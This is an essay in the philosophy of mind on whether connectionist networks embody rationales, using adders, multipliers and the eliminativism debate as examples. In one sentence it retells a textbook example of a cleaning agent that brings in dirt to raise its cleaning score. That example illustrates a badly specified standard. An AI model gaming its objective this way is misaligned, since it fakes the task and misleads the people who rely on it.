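# Can neural networks act on reasons without sentence-like representations?

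## What does it mean for a network to have a rationale?

Connectionism is an approach in cognitive science that uses networks of simple units, which loosely resemble neurons, to try to explain abilities such as recognising faces, reading and reasoning. Its older rival, the classical view, likens the mind to a digital computer that processes a symbolic language. Many of the abilities both approaches try to explain are subject to norms. For example, an inference can be valid or invalid, a belief warranted or unwarranted, and a sum right or wrong. Philosophers have therefore asked whether a network that stores no sentences and applies no written rules could reach its conclusions because of the reasons for them, or whether its conclusions could only happen to be the ones those reasons support.

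Arithmetic gives a small version of the problem. Two devices can both add any pair of whole numbers from 0 to 99 without error, but in different ways. The lookup adder stores a table of 10,000 entries, one for each pair. Given 47 and 38, it finds the row for 47 and the column for 38 and prints the entry there, 85. The carrying adder stores only the 100 sums of single digits. It adds 7 and 8 to get 15, writes the 5, carries the 1, then adds 4, 3 and the carried 1 to get 8, so it also prints 85.

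The two adders are equally accurate, but one possible difference is that the carrying adder's steps follow the facts that make 85 the sum of 47 and 38. Four tens and seven ones, plus three tens and eight ones, make seven tens and fifteen ones, which is eight tens and five ones, and each part of this proof corresponds to part of the device's working. In the lookup adder, nothing connects the entry for 47 and 38 with the entry for 47 and 39. Whoever compiled the table presumably had to add, but their reasons for each entry are not part of the device.

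Damaging or extending the two adders shows how they differ. Changing one entry in the lookup table makes one sum wrong. Changing the carrying adder's stored value for 7 + 8 from 15 to 14 makes 199 of the 10,000 sums wrong. These are the 100 sums with that pair in the ones column and the 100 with it in the tens column, with 77 + 88 counted only once because it has the pair in both. To handle numbers up to 999, the lookup adder needs a million entries, while the carrying adder needs only to repeat a step it already performs one more time.

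The philosopher Robert Cummins, in *"How does it work?" vs. "What are the laws?"*, similarly compares two multipliers. One uses the partial-products method taught in school, and the other adds repeatedly. Both return correct products, but the repeated-addition machine takes twice as long to multiply by 24 as by 12, whereas the other machine's time rises in steps with the number of digits. Such side effects can help to decide between two theories of the same ability. They can also mislead, because a third machine could work out how long repeated addition would take and time its answers to match. Both of Cummins's multipliers calculate their answers, so the contrast between them is less stark than the one between the adders. He has asked elsewhere whether explaining a cognitive capacity requires finding a rationale in the system that has it.

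### Units, weights and activation patterns

A connectionist network consists of connected units. Each unit has an activation, a number that often lies between 0 and 1, and each connection has a strength, called its weight, which can be positive or negative. In the usual calculation, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism*, one unit's influence on another is its activation multiplied by the weight of the connection. The receiving unit adds up these influences and passes the total through an activation function. The simplest such function is a threshold. In the encyclopedia's example the threshold is 0.65, so a total of 0.7 turns the unit on (activation 1) and a total of 0.2 leaves it off (activation 0). Other networks use a smooth curve instead.

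Suppose a unit should come on for birds. It receives input from three units that stand for "has feathers", "swims" and "flies", and the weights, invented here for illustration, are 0.9, −0.2 and 0.5. A penguin has feathers, swims and does not fly, so the inputs are 1, 1 and 0:

(1 × 0.9) + (1 × −0.2) + (0 × 0.5) = 0.7

The total exceeds the threshold, so the unit turns on. A sparrow, which has feathers and flies, scores 1.4 and also turns it on. A trout scores −0.2 and a bat 0.5, so the unit stays off for both.

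The list (1, 1, 0) is an activation pattern, the activity of a group of units at one moment. It is also a point in a three-dimensional space, with one dimension per unit, where the four animals sit at four corners of a cube. The space of all the patterns a group of units could take is its activation space. Nobody can picture the space for a hundred units, but distance and direction work as they do in the cube. In the cube, the penguin at (1, 1, 0) is closer to the trout at (0, 1, 0) than to the sparrow at (1, 0, 1), so distance in this space doesn't reliably separate birds from fish.

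Most networks have hidden units between input and output, whose activation patterns need not preserve the arrangement of the inputs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* describes NETtalk, a network that Sejnowski and Rosenberg trained in 1987 to pronounce English text. Its hidden units came to produce one characteristic pattern for vowels and another for consonants. Each pattern spread across all the hidden units, so no single unit stood for "vowel". The philosopher Nicholas Shea has proposed that relations between clusters of such patterns in activation space, rather than individual activations, carry the content.

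Nobody sets the weights of a large network by hand. Two layers of 100 units each, fully connected, already have 10,000 of them. Training does the job instead, and a simple method called the delta rule shows how:

change in weight = learning rate × (desired output − actual output) × input activation

Suppose the weight from "has feathers" starts at 0.6 instead of 0.9. The penguin now gives a total of 0.4, so the unit stays off and the error is 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, the learning rule adds 0.1 to the weights from the two active inputs, "has feathers" and "swims", and leaves the weight from "flies" unchanged. The total rises to 0.6, still too low. A second correction brings the weights to 0.8, 0 and 0.5 and the total to 0.8, and the unit turns on. It now sorts all four animals correctly, although its weights differ from the ones above and nobody wrote down a rule about feathers.

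Networks with hidden units need an extension of this method called backpropagation, which estimates how much each hidden unit contributed to the error and adjusts the earlier weights accordingly. Today's large language models and image generators are also connectionist networks. Cummins points out that a programmer who has enough examples with correct answers can train a network to do a task without knowing how to do the task, and may have little idea afterwards how the network does it.

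### Symbols and the rules that move them

A symbolic representation is a sentence-like internal representation built from reusable parts, and a system processes it according to how those parts are arranged. Porot and Mandelbaum (2025), in *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, contrast the phrase "a red dog" with a picture of one. The word "red" can be separated from the phrase more easily than the colour can be separated from the picture, because the patch that carries the colour also carries the shape of the dog. Parts of a sentence can also change places and keep their identity, as when "Louise called Abdel" becomes "Abdel called Louise". The philosopher Tim van Gelder proposed a widely accepted test in 1990, which is that producing a sentence-like representation requires producing its constituents. For example, writing "John loves Mary" requires writing "John", "loves" and "Mary".

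A classical program can draw a conclusion by working on such parts. Porot and Mandelbaum use the everyday case of running out of coffee, and a much simplified program for it might begin with two strings in memory:

COFFEE IS OUT

IF COFFEE IS OUT THEN I SHOULD STOP AT THE STORE

The program looks for a string that starts with IF. It takes the piece between IF and THEN and compares it, character by character, with the other strings in memory. When it finds a match, it copies whatever follows THEN into memory as a new string. This inference is called modus ponens, which concludes "Q" from "P" and "if P then Q". The procedure doesn't depend on the strings being about coffee, and it would work equally well with nonsense words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* (1998) includes this feature in its definition, which says that the operations respond causally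 only to the syntactic properties, or form, of representations. The inference is still valid, because "Q" must be true if "P" and "if P then Q" are both true. So this process never derives a false string from true ones, even though it responds only to form.

### Two senses of "propositional"

A proposition is what someone believes or asserts, and it can be true or false. On one account, it is the set of possible situations in which it is true, so it has no words or word order. "Louise is taller than Abdel" and "Abdel is shorter than Louise" are different sentences, but they are true in exactly the same situations, so on this account they express the same proposition.

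The adjective "propositional" can mean that a representation has content that is true or false, or that it has a sentence-like format. Maps have such content without the format. A map that shows a bridge where the river has none is wrong, just as a sentence would be, but the map has no subject or predicate. Porot and Mandelbaum give the example of a picture of a park without a rabbit, which can stand in for "there is no rabbit in the park" although no part of it means "not". The command "shut the door" has the format of a sentence but is neither true nor false.

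Networks have provided examples of content without sentence-like format since 1943, when the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts showed that neuron-like units could compute logical functions. Suppose two input units stand for the truth of "p" and the truth of "q", with 1 for true and 0 for false, and each connects to an output unit with a weight of 0.4. If the output unit's threshold is 0.65, it comes on only when both inputs are on. On this reading, its activity means that p and q are both true, which can be the case or not. But the activity is a single number, with no part that stands for "p" or for "and". With a threshold of 0.3, the same unit would compute "p or q". The modeller chose this reading of the units, and a trained network doesn't come with one.

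According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a pattern in a larger network can encode "John loves Mary" without containing any explicit representation of John, loving or Mary. Information about them can be recovered from the pattern, but the network can process the pattern correctly without recovering it first. *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 paper and the best-known attack on connectionism, draws a similar distinction. It says that connectionists and classicists both posit mental states that represent, but only classicists are committed to states with combinatorial structure. A network might therefore have content that can be true or false without having a sentence-like format. It might also have both, since engineers can wire units together into a symbol processor, and some connectionists think that the brain is one.

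### Reasons, mechanisms and norms

Logical dependencies are relations between propositions, such as entailment, incompatibility and support. For example, penguins are birds, and penguins do not fly, but most birds do. "Tux is a penguin" and "penguins are birds" together entail "Tux is a bird". "All birds fly" is incompatible with penguins being birds that do not fly, but "most birds fly" is not. "Tux is a bird" supports "Tux flies" without entailing it.

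New information can remove the support a fact gives to a conclusion, but it cannot undo an entailment. Suppose an aviary holds 90 sparrows that can fly and 10 penguins that cannot. A visitor who knows this but knows nothing about Tux except that it is one of the birds should give a 90 per cent chance that Tux can fly. On learning that Tux is a penguin, the visitor should lower that to zero. By contrast, "Tux is a penguin" and "penguins are birds" entail "Tux is a bird", and no further fact can change that.

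A rationale consists of the considerations that make a conclusion or action the right one, together with how they support it. For the conclusion that Tux does not fly, the considerations are that Tux is a penguin and that penguins do not fly. They support it partly because a fact about penguins outweighs a looser fact about birds in general. A rational explanation uses a rationale to show why the system's other states warranted a conclusion or action. A mechanistic explanation shows how parts and their causal interactions produce a result. Suppose a unit for "flies" receives a weight of 0.8 from "bird" and −0.9 from "penguin", again with a threshold of 0.65. A sparrow turns on "bird" alone, and the total of 0.8 switches the unit on. A penguin turns on both inputs, and the total of −0.1 leaves it off. This is a complete mechanistic explanation of the network's output, and it does not refer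 to reasons.

Cummins calls the distance between the two vocabularies Leibniz's gap. Leibniz imagined walking into a thinking machine enlarged to the size of a mill. He held that a visitor would find only parts pushing one another and nothing to explain a perception.

A system can conform to a norm, represent it, or embody it. It conforms to the norm if its outputs agree with it, as the lookup adder's outputs agree with arithmetic. It represents the norm if it contains a representation of it, such as a stored sentence about when to carry. That representation may have no effect. If an engineer stored the sentence in a part of the lookup adder's memory that no process reads, the device would still look up every sum. A system embodies a norm if its organisation lets the relations that make a conclusion correct also help to produce it, whether or not anyone has written those relations down. For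 example, a mechanical adder can carry correctly without any stored instructions if each wheel pushes the next one forward by one place as it passes nine.

Work on connectionism draws similar distinctions in terms of rules. *Representations without Rules, Connectionism and the Syntactic Argument* distinguishes systems that are governed by a rule from systems that are merely described by one. *Connectionism, Rule Following, and Symbolic Manipulation* contrasts rules embodied in a network's wiring with rules represented by explicit symbols, and argues that people sometimes follow explicit rules, which they adopt very quickly. A network may also fit a rule only approximately. *On the proper treatment of connectionism* describes models that appear, at a high level, to apply one rule after another, while at a lower level many units satisfy many soft numerical constraints at once. Their behaviour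 typically departs from the rules in some cases.

Embodying a norm is also less specific than running a particular algorithm. A different carrying adder could add the tens first to get 70, add the ones to get 15, and then combine the two. It would rely on the same facts about place value, despite the different order of steps. Clark, in *Connectionism, competence, and explanation*, discusses descriptions at this middle level as competence models. They give the abstract structure of a solution, which can include far more than the function a system computes, but leave open which algorithm carries it out.

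The "flies" unit conforms to the norm for sparrows and for penguins, and it stores no sentence about either. It is harder to tell whether the unit embodies anything. The negative weight might function as an exception, cancelling the support that being a bird gives to flying, or the unit might amount to a lookup table with two rows. Its outputs in these two cases fit both descriptions, so choosing between them requires other tests: an interpretation fixed in advance, generality across contents, a causal role, and room for error.

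## Why should explaining cognition require a rationale?

Digestion has causes but no rationale. Enzymes cut the proteins in a meal into amino acids, which pass through the gut wall into the blood, and a physiologist who has described those events has explained how the body digests protein. Digestion can fail, but the proteins aren't evidence for the amino acids they become. Working out 47 + 38 also has causes, but the two numbers are reasons for answering 85 rather than anything else.

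In 1995 Cummins published a paper called *Connectionism and the Rationale Constraint on Cognitive Explanation*. A rationale constraint is a requirement that an explanation of a cognitive capacity find a rationale in the system as well as a set of causes. One can reconstruct an argument for it in four steps, partly from Cummins's other writings, which include a 1991 paper on computation with Georg Schwarz:

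1. Standards of correctness pick out cognitive capacities.
2. To explain such a capacity is to explain how a system meets the standard other than by accident.
3. A system does this only if it has states related as reason and conclusion, and that relation helps to explain why one state leads to the other.
4. A purely causal description doesn't mention the relation, so it leaves out part of the explanation.

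### Picking out a capacity

Cummins and Schwarz imagined someone on an archaeological expedition who digs up a device with a small window and twelve buttons, each marked with an unfamiliar symbol. Pressing certain sequences of buttons makes symbols appear in the window, but only ten of the twelve ever appear. The finder guesses that these ten are digits, tries a few inputs and discovers that the display always matches the product of two numbers. As Slivovsky (2009) reports in *Renewing Cognitive Science*, Cummins and Schwarz used this case to define a multiplier as a device in which causing a representation of two numbers causes a representation of their product. Pressing the buttons presumably also warms the device and wears down its springs, but arithmetic distinguishes multiplying from these other effects.

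Other capacities are harder to specify. Cummins argues that no single function from board positions to moves amounts to playing intelligent chess, because good players choose different moves in the same position. In practice, the only way to specify a chess function is to write an algorithm for it, which leaves no independent description of the capacity to compare rival explanations against. But even a partial standard can be useful. The rules of chess determine which moves are legal, and the results of games give a rough measure of which moves are good.

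A badly chosen standard can also pick out the wrong capacity. Slivovsky repeats a warning from Russell and Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence about a cleaning agent scored by how much dirt it cleans up. The agent could raise its score by bringing in dirt each morning and cleaning it up. Training a network doesn't avoid this problem because, as Cummins notes, someone still has to specify the inputs and correct responses in the training set.

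### Right by luck, by law or by calculation

Specifying a capacity doesn't explain it. Cummins recalls Molière's joke about doctors who say that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue". Saying that something returns products because it is a multiplier is no better. He makes the same complaint about the laws of psychology. The McGurk effect, for example, is the tendency to hear the consonant a speaker's mouth appears to make, but citing it doesn't explain why anyone hears that consonant. Predicting something accurately doesn't explain it either. People predicted the tides from tables for centuries before Newton explained them.

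An explanation also has to rule out luck. A machine that prints numbers at random will sometimes print 85 after someone enters 47 + 38, but it isn't adding. Step 2 is right about that, but ruling out luck doesn't yet bring in reasons, as another of Cummins and Schwarz's examples shows. A falling apple satisfies the equation D = at²/2, where D is the distance fallen, a the acceleration and t the time. With an acceleration of 9.8 metres per second squared, it falls 4.9 metres in one second and 19.6 metres in two. The match with the equation is no accident, but the apple doesn't compute the distance.

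Suppose air resistance slows the apple, so that it falls only 19 metres in two seconds. The mistake was made by whoever applied an equation that ignores air, not by the apple. But if a calculator shows 19 when someone asks for the distance in a vacuum, the calculator is wrong, because its display represents a distance, while the apple's position doesn't. Step 2 therefore needs a narrower reading, on which a system meets a standard only if its states represent what the standard is about.

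Cummins and Schwarz held that computing a function means executing an algorithm for it. The system merely satisfies each elementary step, as the apple satisfies its equation, and it computes the function because of how the steps are organised. In Cummins's example, 27 × 32, the school method multiplies 27 by 2 to get 54 and by 30 to get 810, then adds these to get 864. The partial products cause the answer, since someone who wrote 64 instead of 54 would get 874. They are also reasons for it, because together with the fact that 32 is 30 + 2 they entail that the answer is 864. The same states are therefore both causes and reasons, as step 3 requires.

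The requirement has limits. Cummins points out that the capacities to multiply 2 by 7 and to add 5 and 1 belong to the person who does the multiplication and not, as far as anyone knows, to the person's components. So a brain or network need not have a separate part for each consideration in a rationale. The most basic steps also have no further reasons behind them. The carrying adder stores 15 as the sum of 7 and 8, and nothing else in the device supports that entry. Requiring a rationale for every elementary step would start a regress, so step 3 can require one only at some level of detail.

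The lookup adder is a more serious problem for step 3. Its states represent numbers and its accuracy is no accident, but the compiler's rationale explains that accuracy. Step 3 fails for any capacity small enough for someone to work out every case beforehand. Step 3 is much more plausible for a capacity that extends to new cases. There are about 8.1 quadrillion ordered pairs of eight-digit numbers, and a person with enough paper and time can multiply any pair, including those nobody has multiplied before. A compiler's reasoning could not explain this ability.

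A complete causal history of someone multiplying 27 by 32 could include every movement of the pencil and every event in the brain. It would still give no ground for treating the slip from 54 to 64 as an error, since in causal terms the slip is just a different sequence of events. According to step 4, such an explanation is incomplete because it lacks this ground, not because it omits a cause. According to *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, connectionist explanations resemble those of the physical sciences. If they resemble them in this respect too, step 4 implies that they are also incomplete.

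### Rationality as a condition of thought

The philosopher Donald Davidson gave a more ambitious reason for bringing rationality into psychology. He argued in *Mental Events* (1970) that ascribing beliefs and desires to people already involves treating them as largely rational. In an example adapted from Slivovsky, a thirsty man sees a glass of water but doesn't drink it. An interpreter will look for a further belief that makes sense of this, perhaps that the water is contaminated, before concluding that the man is behaving irrationally. Davidson allowed for plenty of error and some irrationality. But he thought a creature's states would not be beliefs at all if they bore no rational relation to one another or to its actions.

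Philosophers call this policy of interpretation the principle of charity. Davidson developed it from the work of W. V. Quine, who held that a translation is probably mistaken if it has speakers agreeing to plain contradictions. In *Functionalism and Anomalous Monism* (1985), John McDowell drew on the principle to contrast two ways of making an event intelligible. One shows that the event is an instance of how things generally happen, which is enough to explain digestion. The other shows that it is, or comes close to being, as it rationally ought to be. McDowell held that belief and desire belong to explanations of the second kind, so a theory built only from the first kind would leave them out.

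If Davidson and McDowell are right, step 4 holds for anything that has beliefs. That doesn't help much with networks, because it leaves open whether a network has beliefs, and we can ask how a calculator multiplies without settling whether it has any. Cummins could hardly rest his constraint on their view, because *The World in the Head* (Cummins 2010) treats beliefs and desires as real but denies that they are the key to understanding the mind at a fundamental level.

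The claim about belief also faces a direct challenge. Gibson (2010), in *Freud, Modularity, and the Principle of Charity*, describes a mental module, a relatively self-contained subsystem, that carries out basic forms of Freudian wish-fulfilment, in which, roughly, a wish that something were so produces a representation that it is so. Gibson argues that such a module violates principles of charity. A defender of Davidson can respond that charity applies to whole persons, not their subsystems. That may save the claim about persons, but activation patterns are also states of subsystems, so the claim would not constrain them.

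### Marr's question "why?"

The vision researcher David Marr arrived at a related requirement without assuming anything about belief. In *Vision* (1982), he distinguished three levels at which to understand an information-processing system. The first, the computational theory, explains what the system computes and why. The second covers the representations and the algorithm, and the third covers the physical machinery. Marr thought researchers who skipped the first level would struggle to make sense of what they found at the other two.

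Marr's example was a cash register, which adds because of how people think prices should combine. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The total shouldn't depend on the order in which goods reach the till, or on whether the customer splits them into two piles and pays for each separately. Returning an item for a refund should cancel its price. Marr thought that only addition meets these conditions. A register that multiplied prices would break the first, since one free item would reduce the bill to zero.

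This is a rationale for computing sums in a shop, but not yet for printing £8.50 on a particular receipt. A register that looked up its totals would share a computational theory with one that added digit by digit and carried, so Marr supports steps 1 and 2 but doesn't establish step 3. The competence models that Clark discusses come closer to establishing it, because they describe the structure of a solution as well as the function computed.

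### Does the standard belong to the interpreter?

Daniel Dennett offered a way to keep rational explanation and give up step 3. Taking what he called the intentional stance means predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and expecting it to act accordingly. Someone playing against a chess computer adopts the stance when they expect it to capture an undefended queen, even if they know nothing about the program. For Dennett, any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in detail has beliefs, whatever is going on inside it.

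*Explanation, Representation and the Dynamical Hypothesis* (2001) makes a similar argument. It accepts that psychology needs to talk about representations, but denies that systematic intelligent behaviour shows that a system contains anything that works like the syntactic structures of a computer program. It proposes that linguistic and representational structures are complicated targets towards which individual brains develop.

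But the intentional stance doesn't distinguish the two adders. Someone who treats both as wanting to give correct sums, and as knowing how, will predict the same outputs from each, and will be right unless someone damages the devices or enters a three-digit number. Dennett could reply that such cases call for the design stance, which predicts what a system will do from how it is built. That is a fair answer, but it means that the intentional stance alone doesn't explain how either device gets its sums right. Cummins similarly worries that explaining behaviour by beliefs and desires may describe a way to achieve the result without describing the way the brain achieves it.

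A community could also set the standard. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) treats rational behaviour as behaviour that fits a culture's epistemic norms, such as its standards for valid arguments and credible evidence. In its formal version, a thought or action is rational if it is a probable continuation of a context that includes those norms. The norms may be stated in the context or implicit in a model's weights, so on this theory a system can follow a norm without storing a statement of it. But an enormous table of probable continuations would also qualify as rational. Like Dennett's, this account can supply the standard in step 1 but doesn't explain how a system meets it.

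### Norms from selection

Ruth Millikan looked for a standard that doesn't depend on an interpreter. On her theory, an item's proper function is roughly what earlier items of its kind did that explains why the kind survived. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helps explain why animals with hearts left descendants. A heart that can't pump is defective even if nobody examines it. Training might play a role in a network similar to that of natural selection, since it keeps weight changes that reduce error.

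Having a proper function doesn't by itself distinguish reasoning from digestion, because the stomach has one too. Millikan therefore added an account of representation. A honeybee's dance guides other bees to nectar, and they find it in the normal way only if the dance corresponds to where the nectar is. If the nectar is somewhere else, the dance is false. So selection can provide a standard for whether a signal is true, as well as for whether something is working properly, even when the signal looks nothing like a sentence.

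Warrant is harder to explain by natural selection. Suppose an animal uses 1 unit of energy when it flees from a rustle in the grass, but loses the equivalent of 100 if it stays and a predator is there. If fleeing always works, it is better on average whenever the chance of a predator is above 1 per cent. At 2 per cent, natural selection could therefore favour an animal that treats every rustle as a predator, although the evidence doesn't warrant that conclusion. Millikan's defenders could say that the animal's state means only "possible danger", which would make it accurate. But the size of the loss from a mistake would still have helped to determine what the state means, and that loss isn't evidence that a predator is there.

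Explaining a capacity by selection also leaves out its mechanism. Cummins argues that evolution might explain why people see depth, but not how they see it. Similarly, an engineer could keep a lookup table because its sums are correct. Its entries would then have the function of giving correct sums, but the table would still have no rationale of its own.

### Norms a system is able to follow

Cummins, Poirier and Roth (2004), in *Epistemological Strata and the Rules of Right Reason*, argue that the standard itself depends partly on the system. Epistemologists commonly describe perfect rationality while ignoring limits of time and memory, then treat actual thinking as a compromise between that ideal and those limits. Cummins, Poirier and Roth object that "ought" implies "can", so nobody can require a system to do what it is unable to do. Differences in architecture, goals and resources produce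 substantial differences in capacity, some of which cannot be eliminated. They conclude that these differences affect which epistemic norms apply, so brains, individual people and science as a whole may not be subject to the same norms.

It seems reasonable to require that a thinker's beliefs be consistent, but checking this can be impractical. One way is to write out a truth table. For 100 independent propositions, the table has 2¹⁰⁰ rows, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. A machine that checked a billion rows a second would need about 40 trillion years to finish. Other methods are often much faster, but no known method is fast in every case.

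Even in very small networks, architecture affects how easily a system can follow a norm. When the unit that detects birds learned to respond to penguins, its weight from "swims" rose from −0.2 to 0. Trout swim too, so the unit's total for trout also rose by 0.2, although it had received no information about trout. A system that stores each belief as a separate sentence can easily follow the norm "revise only what the new evidence bears on". For a system that stores many beliefs in the same weights, following it exactly may be impossible. If so, the argument from "ought implies can" supports a weaker norm, perhaps that learning should disturb unrelated conclusions as little as possible.

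A system's limits can affect what it is fair to require of it, but they don't change which conclusions are correct. So a network's inability to track entailment doesn't show that the norms of logic don't apply to it, or that there is nothing for a rationale to explain. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) presses a related complaint, that networks fail to explain systematic abilities that people have. A calculator with an eight-digit display isn't defective because it can't show a twelve-digit product, but if it shows only the last eight digits, that number is still not the product. Likewise, the inference from "P" and "if P then Q" to "Q" is valid whether or not a network can track it.

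### What a mechanism would need

Step 1 still holds after these replies, whether the standard comes from interpreters, communities or selection, and step 2 holds on its narrower reading. Step 3 holds for capacities that extend to cases no one has worked out in advance. A system with such a capacity must be organised so that it can itself get from considerations to the conclusions they support. The argument does not require those considerations to take the form of sentences.

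Cummins and Schwarz rely on an interpretation function, a mapping from physical states to the numbers they represent. Slivovsky objects that if we are free enough in choosing the mapping, every physical system executes some algorithm. He cites Hilary Putnam's argument that every ordinary open system realises every abstract finite automaton, a computing machine defined by a fixed list of states and the transitions between them. For example, someone could record three successive temperatures of a cooling stone, label them "47", "38" and "85", and claim that the stone has added 47 and 38. David Chalmers tried to block such cases by requiring that separate parts of a computational state correspond to separate regions of the physical system, with matching causal relations between them. He accepted that most systems would still implement more than one computation.

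Fixing the interpretation in advance rules out the stone, because its temperatures will almost certainly give the wrong answer to the next sum if the labels stay the same.

A fixed mapping still doesn't show that the content plays any part in the explanation. Egan makes this point about an adder in *How to think about mental content*. On the usual account of computation, a state carries information if and only if an interpretation function assigns it a content, but Egan asks what, if anything, that assignment contributes to explaining mentality. An experimenter can test for an embodied rationale by changing a state that stands for a consideration and checking whether the conclusion changes as the new consideration would warrant. In the multiplier, replacing 54 with 64 should turn 864 into 874. If the replacement produces 12 or makes the display go blank, the state has a causal role, but the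 experiment gives no evidence that it works as a reason.

Real devices also make mistakes, and a few mistakes don't show that the rationale is absent. *Marr's Three Levels* compares an adder that overflows only on extremely large numbers with one that overflows on anything above 7. The first is still an adder for most purposes, while the second probably isn't, and there may be no general rule for where to draw the line. The pattern of errors can be more informative than their number. Suppose two networks both get 95 per cent of additions right. If one fails mainly on sums with long chains of carries, it may well be carrying imperfectly. If the other's errors are scattered, so that it fails on 47 + 38 but not on 47 + 39 or 48 + 38, it looks more like a lookup table with some wrong entries.

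## Why do networks seem to lack rationales?

Even the lookup adder stores each fact in its own place, so the entry behind a particular answer can be identified. Trained networks rarely have anything like an entry, because the same weights contribute to many different answers. Some philosophers conclude that no particular belief can be the reason for what such a network does. Others argue that a network could have states with definite contents and still lack a rationale, because what the states mean would have nothing to do with which state causes which.

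### Sixteen statements, one set of weights

In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) trained a small network to tell true statements from false ones. It has 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. They encoded each statement as 16 digits, eight for the animal and eight for the feature, so "dogs have fur" is 11000011 00001111 and "cats have fur" is 11001100 00001111. They used backpropagation to train it on the 16 statements in this table until the output was above 0.9 for every true statement and below 0.1 for every false one. A dash marks a combination they left out of training.

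| | fur | paws | fleas | legs | scales | fins | gills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs have | true | true | true | true | false | false | – |
| Cats have | true | true | true | – | – | false | false |
| Fish have | – | – | false | false | true | true | true |

The task requires hidden units. Without them, the output unit would add a contribution from the animal digits to a contribution from the feature digits. Accepting "fish have scales" and rejecting "dogs have scales" would require fish to contribute more than dogs. Accepting "dogs have legs" and rejecting "fish have legs" would require the opposite, so the network couldn't get all four sentences right.

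The whole network, Network A, has 68 weights and 5 biases (a bias is a number that a unit adds to its total). Every answer depends on many of these numbers, and each number helps encode many statements. Ramsey and his co-authors therefore thought it made no sense to ask whether the network's representation of one statement had caused a particular answer. They also trained Network B on the same statements plus "fish have eggs". In a memory made of sentences, learning this would mean adding one sentence. But Networks A and B differed in many places, and no single difference corresponded to the extra fact.

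Ordinary explanations often depend on which belief someone used. In one of their examples, Inspector Clouseau believes the butler claims to have spent the evening at the village hotel and taken the morning train back. Clouseau also believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train no longer runs. Either belief would let him conclude that the butler is lying. We ordinarily assume there is a fact about which one he relied on. He may have used only his belief about the train, even if he has known for weeks that the hotel is closed. If Clouseau's memory worked like Network A, it is hard to see what would make it true that he used one belief and not the other.

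Ramsey and colleagues use the term "propositional modularity" for the common-sense assumption that beliefs are separate states with contents, and that each can play a causal role in some episodes of thinking and not in others. They conclude that if networks of this kind turn out to be the best account of human belief, then beliefs as common sense conceives them do not exist, just as phlogiston does not. They take no position on whether such networks are the best account.

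Network A accepted "cats have legs" and rejected "cats have scales", although its training included neither. The rejection is a little surprising because the training statement with the closest code, "cats have paws", is true and differs in only two digits. A table that filled gaps by copying the nearest entry would have accepted "cats have scales". Still, two correct answers are weak evidence that the network can do more than repeat its 16 training answers. Guessing would get both right a quarter of the time, and a network with 73 adjustable numbers has plenty of room to memorise 16 answers. If the network does have a reason for rejecting "cats have scales", that reason presumably draws on several facts at once, such as that cats share fur, paws and fleas with dogs, and that dogs don't have scales.

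### Does a belief need its own place?

Two beliefs can share all their weights and still have separate effects. Suppose an output unit has two inputs, and a positive total means "true" while zero means "no opinion". Statement p is encoded as (1, 1) and q as (1, −1). With weights (1.5, 1.5), p totals 3 and q totals 0, so the unit classifies only p as true. With weights (0.5, −0.5), p totals 0 and q totals 1, so it classifies only q as true. Adding the two sets gives weights of (2, 1) and totals of 3 and 1, so the unit classifies both statements as true.

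The weights 2 and 1 each contribute to the responses to both p and q. But subtracting (0.5, −0.5) from them removes the belief that q without changing the response to p. This works because the two input patterns are at right angles to each other. In Network A, the codes overlap heavily and the hidden units respond nonlinearly, so we cannot read an equally simple subtraction off its weights.

Ramsey and his co-authors concede that a hidden system of separate encoding would seriously undermine their argument, but they leave it to critics to find one. Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, cites a very simple distributed network, described by Forster and Saidel, in which an experimenter can add or delete a single representation. The comparison between Networks A and B is weak support for Ramsey's argument, because two networks that start with different random weights usually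 end up with different weights even if they learn the same facts. So unless A and B started with the same weights, their differences don't show what learning about fish eggs does to a network.

Ramsey and his co-authors also argued that networks that accept "dogs have fur" have nothing in common that connectionist theory could describe. If so, a connectionist psychology couldn't generalise about everyone who believes that dogs have fur. In *Beyond Eliminativism*, Clark replies that good higher-level descriptions can group mechanisms that differ physically. The concept of belief might do this even if it doesn't pick out separate states in any individual's processing.

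Clark used cluster analysis to make this plausible. An experimenter gives a trained network each input and records the activation pattern of its hidden units. A program then joins the two closest patterns, replaces them with their average, and repeats this until all the patterns belong to a single tree. Versions of NETtalk, a network that pronounces English text, started from different random weights and ended with different weights, but their trees were similar, with the main division between vowels and consonants.

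Some invented numbers show how this can happen. In one network with two hidden units, "dogs have fur" produces the pattern (0.9, 0.2), "cats have fur" (0.8, 0.3) and "fish have legs" (0.1, 0.9). In another network, the same statements produce (0.3, 0.9), (0.2, 0.8) and (0.9, 0.1). The activations are different, but in both networks the patterns for the two statements about fur are about 0.14 apart, and the pattern for "fish have legs" is about 1 away from the one for "dogs have fur". A psychologist could use this shared arrangement to put the two networks in one category.

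Clark's reply counts against the claim that such networks have nothing in common, but it leaves two other problems. Stich raises one in *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism* (1994), a review of Clark's book *Associative Engines*. He asks at what point in training a network begins to represent a pattern, and when, if ever, it misrepresents one. An experimenter who labels the clusters only after seeing which outputs they lead to can't answer the second question, because no output could then count as a mistake.

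The Clouseau example raises the other problem. Two networks could have the same tree but rely on different facts, because the tree shows which patterns are close together but not which of them affect the answer.

Ramsey and his co-authors also objected to treating activation patterns as beliefs because the patterns don't last long enough. Most people have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, but an activation pattern exists only while the network is processing the relevant input. This is a good reason not to identify beliefs with activation patterns, but it matters less for rationales. When someone multiplies 27 by 32 using the school method, the partial product 54 exists only during the calculation, yet it is still a reason for answering 864. The person's knowledge of how to multiply has to last longer, and in a network the weights could store that knowledge.

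### What common sense leaves open

Egan rejects the inference from "no separate part of the network represents this proposition" to "the representation of this proposition has no causal role". The inference needs the further premise that only a separate part can have a causal role, and she points out that Ramsey, Stich and Garon never argue for it.

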